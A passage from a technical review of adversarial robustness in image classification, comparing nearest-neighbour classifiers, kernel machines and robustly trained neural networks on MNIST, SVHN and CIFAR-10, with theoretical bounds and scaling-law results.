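where K is the matrix of kernel values between training points, y contains the labels and λ is a positive constant. Each coefficient depends on all the labels, so a kernel machine is not a weight function, and the limit theorems for kernel rules don't cover it. With a very narrow kernel, however, K is close to the identity matrix and α is almost proportional to y, which brings back the ordinary kernel vote. Yadav and colleagues found that narrower kernels were more robust.

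The table gives accuracy without an attack and then robust accuracy. The MNIST rows are from Schott and colleagues, and the others are from Yadav and colleagues. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and QMNIST is a reconstruction of MNIST. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes many small steps that increase the classifier's loss while staying within the permitted distance.

| Data | Perturbation | Attack | Local classifier | Convolutional network | Second network |
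|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Euclidean, 1.5 | Several combined | Nearest neighbour: 96.9%, 53% | 99.1%, 8% | Madry: 98.8%, 35% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | Several combined | Nearest neighbour: 96.9%, 22% | 99.1%, 0% | Madry: 98.8%, 88% |
| MNIST | 12 pixels | Several combined | Nearest neighbour: 96.9%, 34% | 99.1%, 19% | Madry: 98.8%, 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.047 | PGD | Kernel machine: 90.3%, 51.7% | 90.5%, 9.0% | WideResNet: 93.6%, 0.0% |
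| KMNIST | ℓ∞, 0.047 | PGD | Kernel machine: 92.6%, 82.5% | 95.5%, 80.2% | WideResNet: 98.6%, 84.2% |
| KMNIST | ℓ∞, 0.078 | PGD | Kernel machine: 92.6%, 69.5% | 95.5%, 57.6% | WideResNet: 98.6%, 30.7% |
| QMNIST | ℓ∞, 0.078 | PGD | Kernel machine: 98.2%, 89.6% | 98.9%, 79.7% | WideResNet: 99.5%, 75.9% |

All the robust accuracies are upper bounds.

### The ranking depends on the metric

On MNIST, nearest neighbours are more robust than Madry's network to Euclidean attacks and to attacks that change only a few pixels, but Madry's network is far more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. The ordinary network is the least robust, or close to it, against all three kinds of attack.

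The nearest-neighbour classifier does badly under ℓ∞ because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large Euclidean distance. Its boundary lies halfway between training images of different classes. If two such images differ equally in m pixels, an attack that changes each of these pixels by t has ℓ∞ size t but Euclidean length t√m. Schott and colleagues report a median adversarial distance of 1.5 in the Euclidean norm and 0.19 in ℓ∞. We would expect this ratio of about 8 if m were about 60. An adversary who may change all 784 pixels by 0.3 can move an image a Euclidean distance of 8.4, more than five times the Euclidean median.

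Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so a classifier can undo most ℓ∞ attacks by rounding. A convolutional network without adversarial training kept 64% accuracy at ε = 0.3 with rounded pixels, compared with 0% for one without rounding. Rounding would probably help nearest neighbours too, but Schott and colleagues tried it only with networks.

They describe Madry's network as overfitting to ℓ∞. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree, because the boundary that is best in one metric can be poor in another. Their example has two classes on concentric spheres. Let the radii be 1 and 3 and the dimension 784. The best Euclidean boundary is the sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes. The best ℓ∞ boundary consists of the points at equal ℓ∞ distance from the two spheres. To find one, put a cube of half-width Δ on top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch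 the outer sphere:

783Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 9, so Δ ≈ 0.098.

The centre of this cube is on the best ℓ∞ boundary, only 0.098 above the inner sphere. A Euclidean adversary therefore has to move a point only a tenth as far as it would to cross the best Euclidean boundary. On this account, the Euclidean weakness of Madry's network results from training for ℓ∞ robustness and need not mean that the training failed.

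### Adversarial examples made for another classifier

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report a seemingly much better result for nearest neighbours on MNIST. They perturbed images by up to 0.5 under ℓ∞ until Madry's network misclassified them all, and nearest neighbours still labelled 78% correctly. The 78% can't be a robust accuracy, because at ε = 0.5 an adversary can make all the images identical. No classifier can then be robust on more than about a tenth of them, since each digit makes up about a tenth of the images.

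The 78% only shows that examples made for the network often don't fool nearest neighbours. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell moved images away from nearby training images of the same class and towards those of other classes, nearest neighbours failed but the network did not. They argue that some of the network's answers were also wrong, because the altered digits had started to look like other digits. They write that most people would read one of them as an 8, but the network labelled it 0 with 0.91 confidence.

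Schott and colleagues' results show how much borrowed examples can overstate robustness. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, nearest neighbours have 78% accuracy against borrowed examples but only 22% against all the attacks combined. At a Euclidean radius of 1.5, the figures are 90% and 53%. The combined attacks found a median Euclidean radius of 1.5, close to the exact mean of 1.49 that Wang, Liu and colleagues computed. There is no such check for ℓ∞, so the true robust accuracy there could be well below 22%.

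*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) has the same weakness. It tests k-NN and other classifiers on HOG features, which record the directions of edges in small blocks of an image. Its adversarial examples come from a neural network, so an adversary who attacked k-NN itself could do more damage. Under a one-step gradient attack, the HOG-based classifiers kept 69–83% of their original accuracy in the most favourable configuration and 18–43% in the least favourable.

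Testing nearest neighbours on adversarial examples made for networks is less of a problem in some synthetic experiments, because the theory guarantees that nearest neighbours are robust there. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell put two classes on concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each, and then added as many as several hundred coordinates that were always 0. Ordinary networks became less robust as the number of extra coordinates grew, while nearest neighbours classified the networks' adversarial examples almost perfectly.

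We can see why from Pythagoras's theorem. If an attack moves x by a vector v at right angles to the plane of the circles, then for every training point xᵢ

‖x + v − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − xᵢ‖² + ‖v‖².

All the squared distances increase by the same amount, so the nearest neighbour stays the same however long v is. The extra coordinates therefore don't help the adversary, and the dense sample makes 1-NN robust almost up to the full radius of 1.

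A network has no such protection. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so a weight on a coordinate that is always 0 keeps its random starting value throughout ordinary gradient training. An adversary can exploit all these random weights at once. In the experiment, between 88% and 97% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of a right angle to the data.

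### Kernel machines under direct attack

Yadav and colleagues attacked the kernel machines themselves, so their results are more informative than those from adversarial examples borrowed from other models. On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machine has almost the same ordinary accuracy as the small convolutional network and nearly six times its robust accuracy at ε = 0.047. On KMNIST and QMNIST, the kernel machine has an advantage only against stronger attacks. At ε = 0.047, the much larger WideResNet leads slightly on KMNIST and by 96.7% to 95.1% on QMNIST, but at 0.078 it trails on both.

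Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are consistently more robust than networks without adversarial training, but these two ridge regression results are exceptions. Some of their other kernel machines did better. On KMNIST at ε = 0.157, kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. However, that network was trained on perturbations of only 0.063, much smaller than those in the test.

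The same Gaussian kernel with ridge regression kept only 12.5%. It is surprising that a different training loss should make a difference of 61 percentage points, although the kernel widths may also have differed. One possible explanation is that the logistic model's gradients mislead the attack. To check this, Yadav and colleagues ran an attack that does not use the model's gradients, and it was weaker than PGD on this model. This is some reassurance, but the attack is not very strong because it estimates a gradient in 784 dimensions from 32 random directions. Yadav and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that attacks tuned on networks make kernel machines look more robust than they are.

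### Photographs

Local classifiers make few errors on handwritten digits unless they are attacked. On MNIST, nearest neighbours has an accuracy of about 97%, which falls to about 22% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3. It makes many more errors on photographs, even without an attack.

Yadav and colleagues report that a Gaussian kernel machine is 62.6% accurate on SVHN, and 34.4% accurate under attack at the usual ε of 0.031. Ordinary errors account for 37 points of the loss and the attack for another 28. As we saw, a classifier exists that is both correct and robust at this radius on all of SVHN's cleaned training images. The kernel machine fails mostly because it doesn't generalise to new images.

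On CIFAR-10, 1-NN on raw pixels has even lower accuracy, probably 18% with ℓ∞ distance, based on figures from Park and colleagues. Its robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 18% at any radius, far below what networks trained for robustness achieve at radius 0.031. This limit applies only to ℓ∞ neighbours, because another distance can give different neighbours and a different accuracy.

Yadav and colleagues tested kernel machines on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, rather than on all ten classes. On four of the five pairs, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4 percentage points. Small convolutional networks performed about as well as the kernel machines against Euclidean attacks and better against ℓ∞ attacks.

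### Learning a better distance

These failures suggest that the problem on photographs is how distance is measured, rather than the vote among neighbours. Two pictures of frogs can differ in almost every pixel, while pictures of a frog and a cat can be close if their backgrounds are similar. An obvious remedy is to learn features that place images of the same class close together, and then search for neighbours using those features.

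The recursive feature machine, the simplest version in the comparison by Yadav and colleagues, learns a linear map. It trains a kernel machine, finds the directions in which the predictions change fastest, stretches the space in those directions, and trains again. Yadav and colleagues tested it on SVHN.

| ℓ∞ radius | Kernel machine | With learned stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 0.004 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
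| 0.008 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 0.016 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 0.031 | 34.4% | 21.3% |

The learned distance makes the classifier 20 points more accurate but less robust. It stretches directions that help to tell the classes apart, so an adversary who moves an image in one of those directions moves it further in the new space.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, uses the features of an ordinary neural network, which can be far more complicated than a linear map. The method does not retrain the network, but changes how it makes predictions:

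1. Run the image through the network and record its representation at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training images with the closest representations.
3. For each possible label, count how many of these neighbours have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for held-out images and their true labels. The label's score is the share of held-out images with a count at least as high.
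5. Predict the label with the highest score.

With three layers and k = 10, for example, an image has 30 neighbours. If 27 are cats, the count for "cat" is the remaining 3. If 20% of the held-out images have a count of 3 or more, the score is 0.2. A low score for every label is a warning that the training data do not support any prediction. The idea is that an adversarial example may be misclassified at the last layer but have neighbours from a class other than the predicted one, or from many classes, at earlier layers.

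An adversary who knows about the defence can attack the choice of neighbours directly. The neighbours' vote has no useful gradient, but the adversary can use the gradients of the representations. The adversary picks a training image of another class and changes the input, within the permitted distance, so that its representations approach those of the chosen image at every layer. Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner's evaluation of the defence, *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), cites earlier work on manipulating representations in this way. The attack's success depends on how far a small change in the pixels can move the representations.

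### How much protection features give

Let g(x) be the feature vector of an input x, and suppose that features of different classes are always more than 2s apart. In feature space, the classifier that picks the nearest class region withstands any movement of up to s. The adversary, however, moves pixels. If g is Lipschitz with constant L, then

dist(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ L · dist(x, x′),

so an attack of size ε moves the features by at most Lε. The prediction is safe if Lε ≤ s, or equivalently if ε ≤ s/L.

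Suppose the features of different classes are 10 apart, so s = 5. With L = 50, the classifier is guaranteed to be robust up to a distance of 0.1 in pixel space. With L = 1,000, that distance falls to 0.005, less than a sixth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the best general bound on L is already 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The true constant may be much smaller, but it is difficult to find for a deep network.

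The cube with randomly labelled corners is an extreme case, in which the last coordinate is t for positive examples and −t for negative ones. If the feature map divides this coordinate by t and ignores the others, the feature is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Nearest neighbours on this feature is then perfectly accurate with only one example of each class. But s = 1 and L = 1/t, so its predictions are safe only against changes of up to s/L = t. With t = 0.001, a change of just over 0.001 can flip every prediction, even though the classes are 2 apart in both the feature space and the original space.

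The Lipschitz bound also limits the radius that any feature map, including a learned one, can guarantee. If two inputs of different classes have features more than 2s apart, the inputs themselves must be more than 2s/L apart. The guaranteed radius s/L therefore never exceeds half the distance between the classes in pixel space.

They can, however, reduce the amount of training data required. By the covering condition from the sample-size bounds, applied in feature space, 1-NN protects x at radius ε if some training image of its own class has features within

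2(s − Lε)

of g(x). With s = 5, L = 50 and ε = 0.05, this distance is 5, half the gap between the classes. A network that packs each class tightly can satisfy this for almost every new image with a modest training set. In pixel space, by contrast, most CIFAR-10 test images probably have no training image of their own class close enough.

The bound on g has to hold for every input the adversary can reach. Comparing the features of real images can't establish this, because a network that is smooth along the data can still be steep just beside it. One solution is to build the network from layers that cannot increase distances, as in the ℓ∞ distance nets mentioned at the beginning, so that L is at most 1.

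Another approach is to train the network for robustness before using its features. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) freezes a trained network and runs k-NN on one of its layers. It argues that robust networks lose accuracy because their output, unlike that of k-NN, cannot change abruptly between two close inputs of different classes. Using k-NN may well improve ordinary accuracy. But if the two inputs are within 2ε of each other, no classifier can classify both correctly and robustly at radius ε, so k-NN cannot remove that part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

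*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports that classifying images by the middle layers of an ordinary ResNet-18 gives 46.1% accuracy on adversarial examples, compared with 4.9% for the network's usual output and 50.7% for adversarial training. If the attack targeted the middle-layer classifier, ordinary training would have produced features almost as robust as those of adversarial training. If it targeted only the network's usual output, the 46.1% would measure accuracy on examples made to fool a different classifier, as the 78% for nearest neighbours on MNIST does.

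## Neural networks trained on separated image data

Neural networks classify CIFAR-10 images far more accurately than nearest neighbours do. The training images are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist at the usual perturbation radius, but the most robust networks still fail on about a quarter of the test images.

### Robust training on four datasets

After measuring the separation of four image datasets, Yang and colleagues trained networks on them. For CIFAR-10 they used a WideResNet and tested it with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. They compared ordinary training with several robust methods, including adversarial training, which fits the network to perturbed copies of the training images, and TRADES, which fits it to the original images and penalises differences between its outputs on each image and the perturbed copy. They also added dropout, which switches off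 a random part of the network at each training step and usually reduces overfitting.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 93.45% |
| TRADES | 84.46% | 48.58% | 91.23% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.69% | 52.32% | 78.81% |

The ordinary network has no robustness even on its own training images, which is unsurprising because its training does not reward robustness. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that such networks fit simple features first and ignore more complex robust ones.

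Adversarial training produces robustness, but mostly on the training images. Robust accuracy is 50 percentage points lower on test images. With TRADES, dropout reduces the gap from 43 points to 26, but mostly because robust accuracy on training images falls by 12 points. On test images it rises by less than 4 points.

A network can fit its training data poorly even when the gap between its training and test accuracy is small. On SVHN, a network trained using TRADES with dropout has a robust accuracy of 69% on training images and 63% on test images. It fails on almost a third of the training images, although a classifier exists that is robust on nearly all of them.

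The distance between classes doesn't predict how well training works. SVHN has the narrowest separation of the four datasets relative to the attack. Its r is only 1.5 times ε, compared with 3.4 times for CIFAR-10, but its best robust accuracy is 11 points higher. MNIST is hardly better separated than CIFAR-10 by this measure, yet its best network reaches 98.7% robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues suggest that robust training either fails to make networks smooth enough or fails to generalise. They measured smoothness by the largest change in output per unit of distance near each test image. On CIFAR-10 the average was 426 for ordinary training, 26 for adversarial training and 8 for TRADES with dropout, so the more robust methods generally produce smoother networks. However, a network trained with a penalty on its gradients averaged 29, close to the adversarially trained network, but had only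 half that network's robust accuracy, so smoothness near the data is not enough if the decision boundary is in the wrong place.

To show that a standard network can represent a robust classifier, Yang and colleagues also trained some networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network had 100.00% accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on the test set. This shows that a WideResNet can be robust on a given set of images, at least against PGD, but it is not evidence that the network would be robust on new images. A large enough network could probably do the same for images with random labels.

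### The best result so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, the top entry has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. The network is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. A modified version of the network has an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but this falls to 73.10% under a different attack.

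Before Bartoldson and colleagues, the record was about 71%. Yang and colleagues' best network is 21 points behind the current record, but this difference does not measure the field's progress, because they wanted to compare training methods, not to get the best performance out of any of them. The record network has about the same ordinary accuracy as Yang and colleagues' ordinary network. But the best ordinary networks have since improved, and *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that adversarial training still substantially lowers ordinary accuracy when the architecture is the same.

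The record network trained on about 300 million generated images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's training set contains. This suggests that a shortage of data was one of the problems.

### Doubling the training data

Prach and Lampert tested this directly in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never moves further than the input does. If an adversary moves an image by a Euclidean distance of ε, the difference between two class scores changes by at most √2·ε, so a prediction is provably safe if the winning score leads by more than that. The certified robust accuracy is the share of images for which the network's prediction is correct and provably safe, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

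Their radius is a Euclidean distance of 36/255, or about 0.14. An adversary who changes each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, about twelve times as far, so their percentages can't be compared with those on RobustBench.

When Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy, up to 62% for the full training set. They used the same architecture throughout and doubled the number of epochs whenever they halved the data, to keep the amount of computation constant. The experiment therefore separates the effect of data from the effects of network size and computation. Training for longer on a fixed set of images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

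A certified accuracy of 95% would take about 100 times as much data if the trend continued in a straight line, but the line has to flatten eventually, as it did on MNIST, where accuracy was already close to 100%. There are signs of flattening on CIFAR-10 too. Adding a million generated images amounts to 4.4 doublings, which at 5 points each would give 84%, but the best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite reached 78.1% with that many. Prach and Lampert found that their own networks gained less and less from generated images when the network's size stayed the same, and they suggest that the quality of the images may be partly responsible.

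Prach and Lampert give two possible reasons why accuracy should rise by a constant amount with each doubling of the training set, both based on nearest neighbours. In one, a prediction depends only on the k closest training images. The n-th image added to the training set is among the k closest to a given test image with probability k/n. As the training set grows from n to 2n images, those k images therefore change about k·ln 2 times on average, regardless of n. If each change raises accuracy by about the same amount, each doubling does too.

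The other reason is that, in data of intrinsic dimension d*, the typical distance to the nearest training image shrinks like n^(−1/d*), which is nearly linear in log n when d* is large. From the distances in CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert estimate that d* is about 28. At that dimension, doubling the data brings the nearest training image only 2.4% closer, and halving the distance would take 2²⁸ (about 270 million) times as much data. They estimate that a nearest neighbour at a Euclidean distance of about 1 would require more than 10³¹ images. The networks reach 62% with 50,000 images, so they do more than copy the nearest label, although they perform better on test images that are similar to a training image.

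### What a robust network cannot use

An ordinary network reaches 94% accuracy with the same 50,000 images, which leaves open why a robust one needs more. Prach and Lampert looked for directions that predict the class but an adversary can easily erase. They used principal component analysis to order the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 by how much the images vary along them. They then kept only some of these directions, converted the data back into images, and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on them.

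| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy on training images | The same on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance but give an ordinary accuracy of 85%. Even the last 1,024, with 0.02% of the variance, give 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. The 1-Lipschitz network cannot use these components even on its training images, and removing them lowers its test accuracy by only one percentage point.

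The variation in the first 16 components is large enough to survive an attack. Without data augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network can reach 97% certified accuracy on the training images using these components alone, but it does not generalize to new images.

The data without components 17 to 512 combine these two problems. An ordinary network still reaches 86% accuracy using the small directions, while certified accuracy falls from 62% to 35%. This is a milder version of the cube with randomly labelled corners, where a tiny coordinate encodes the label and a network can use the large coordinates only by memorising each corner's label. Unlike the cube, real images have middle components, which are large enough to be useful under attack and regular enough to be learned.

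The table compares two kinds of network, so architecture might account for some of the difference. Prach and Lampert checked this by training one 1-Lipschitz architecture with two settings of the same loss function. One setting gave 93.2% ordinary accuracy and no certified robustness, and the other gave 76.8% ordinary accuracy and 61.7% certified robustness. The architecture can therefore generalise well when robustness is not required.

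These results also make mislabelled images an unlikely explanation for the shortfall at this radius. A Euclidean change of 0.14 spread evenly over an image changes each value by about 0.0025, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Such a change probably does not often turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, but 38% of the test images still lack a certificate.

### Enough capacity for the training set

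The networks' limited robustness is not due to a lack of capacity to fit the existing data. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs without augmentation, using a loss that demands a larger margin. A fully connected network became almost perfectly robust on the training images, even at a radius of 1, seven times their usual radius. These results are certified, so weak attacks cannot explain them. Accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius.

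Theory also indicates that fitting the training set robustly does not require an impractically large network. According to *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a network with roughly n·d parameters can be robust on any n separated training points in d dimensions if the attack radius is below r/2. For CIFAR-10, this is about 154 million parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues has more than 300 million.

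*The Cost of Robustness* gives sharper bounds for Euclidean attacks. They depend on ρ, the ratio of the attack radius to the separation constant (half the smallest distance between differently labelled points). When ρ is extremely small, robustness needs no more parameters than ordinary memorisation, which takes about √n. For ρ above 1/(5√d), about n·d²·ρ⁴ parameters are enough.

CIFAR-10 had no conflicts at a Euclidean radius of 2 in the calculation of the lowest possible robust error, so the separation constant of its training set is at least 2. At the radius of 0.14, ρ is therefore at most 0.07, and about 12 million parameters suffice, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With ρ close to 1, the same formula gives 470 billion. For some datasets, the first layer must have at least ρ²·d units if n is larger than d, but this is only 15 units at ρ = 0.07 and d = 3,072.

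### Capacity for images outside the training set

Being robust on new images can require a far larger network. Li and colleagues prove that for some data, every network with a robust test error below a certain constant needs exponentially many parameters in d. This remains true when a hyperplane separates the classes, when the classes are far apart, and when the attack is arbitrarily weak. Their data replace the corners of the cube with a finer grid of points whose labels can be arbitrary.

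A simplified count shows why network size matters. The cube has M = 2^(d−1) corners, which can be labelled in 2^M ways. Networks described by b bits can represent at most 2^b classifiers. Suppose that for every labelling, some such network must classify at least 90% of the attacked corners correctly. Each classifier is that accurate for at most 2^(0.47M) labellings, so b must be at least 0.53M. In 23 dimensions this is 2.2 million bits, or 70,000 parameters of 32 bits each, which is easily manageable. In 100 dimensions it is about 10²⁸ parameters. Li and colleagues use the VC dimension instead of counting bits, so their result also holds for parameters of unlimited precision.

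They conjecture that real networks are less robust on test images than on training images because practical models are not expressive enough. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it happens on photographs. Inserting the dimension and ℓ∞ separation of CIFAR-10 into their bound gives about 10³⁴⁵ parameters. This figure would apply if CIFAR-10's labels were as irregular as those on the grid, but they evidently are not.

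Li and colleagues also consider data on a k-dimensional surface, with an adversary who can't leave it. For a broad class of such surfaces, the sufficient network size is exponential in k, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, instead of in d. For some data an exponential size is also necessary. Their lower bound is of order

(2r·√(d/k))^(−k/2).

With r = 0.106, d = 3,072 and Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 for k, the expression is far below 1, so the bound is trivial and gives no reason to think that photographs need enormous networks. The result also does not cover perturbations that leave the surface, which an actual adversary can use.

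Prach and Lampert's experiment does not refute the conjecture either. As they point out, a network can be large enough for 50,000 images and still too small for the whole distribution. To test whether it is large enough for the distribution, one has to train it on more different images than it can memorise.

### A separate term for each explanation

Bartoldson and colleagues did this with generated images. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images, nearly all of which the network saw only once. They then fitted formulas to the loss on perturbed test images. For generated images as good as real ones, one of these is

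L = A/P^α + B/n^β + E,

where P is the number of parameters, n is the number of training images, and the other symbols on the right are constants. The first term is what a larger network could remove, and the second is what more data could remove. The constant E remains however large both become.

According to the fit, the best use of additional computation is to increase P and n at about the same rate, so capacity and data both limit robustness. The previous record network had 267 million parameters, too many for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, was about 1 point more robust.

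Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their fits that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Getting close to this would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network used. The 90% figure is uncertain because it is a very long extrapolation from the experiments and assumes perfect generated images.

The formula can separate the effects of capacity and data from everything else, but it can't be used to determine what causes the constant E. E could reflect a weakness shared by all the networks, which have similar architectures and training methods. It could also reflect perturbed images that no longer match their labels.

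### Images that people also misread

To investigate the labels, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of their team and GPT-4 classified each image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, which was about 25% lower than their accuracy on the original versions. The attack doesn't explain all of their errors, because people misclassify at least a tenth of these small images even when they are unperturbed.

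If people correctly classified every image that the network did, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted limit for networks, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as evidence that E comes from invalid images.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers, or one confident person, gave the original label. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, or about 280, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. In the others, no object was clearly visible.

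Invalid images therefore account for 28% of the network's errors, or about 7 of the 26 percentage points by which it falls short of perfect accuracy. The other 1,902 misclassified images were still recognisable by the study's criterion. When Bartoldson and colleagues leave out the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises only to 79.49%, while the human average rises to 96.46%. Wrong labels could explain most of the gap between the predicted 90% limit and perfect accuracy, but not most of the gap between current networks and that limit.

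The study can distinguish mislabelling from the other explanations because people do not share the networks' limits on training data or size. But the study is small, and all the human participants were members of the research team who saw only images that the network had misclassified. The attacks targeted the network, so an adversary who targeted people might fool them more often.

Each of the 280 misleading pictures is within 0.031 of a real photograph, but most of the people saw a different class in it. If we count these pictures as possible inputs and label them as people do, the separation parameter r is at most 0.016 instead of the 0.106 measured on CIFAR-10, and perfect robustness at 0.031 is impossible.

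The benchmark always counts the original photograph's label as correct, so Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible on the benchmark itself does not follow. If the original photographs are separated, the classifier that picks the nearest class region would give the correct label to any picture within 0.031 of a test photograph. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained with access to the test images come close to doing this.

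The misleading pictures are an obstacle, however, for a network that has to learn from examples, because it must label a picture that looks like one class as another based on where the picture came from. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the attacks used in adversarial training also produce invalid images, so the network may learn the wrong label for what is visible in some of its training data.
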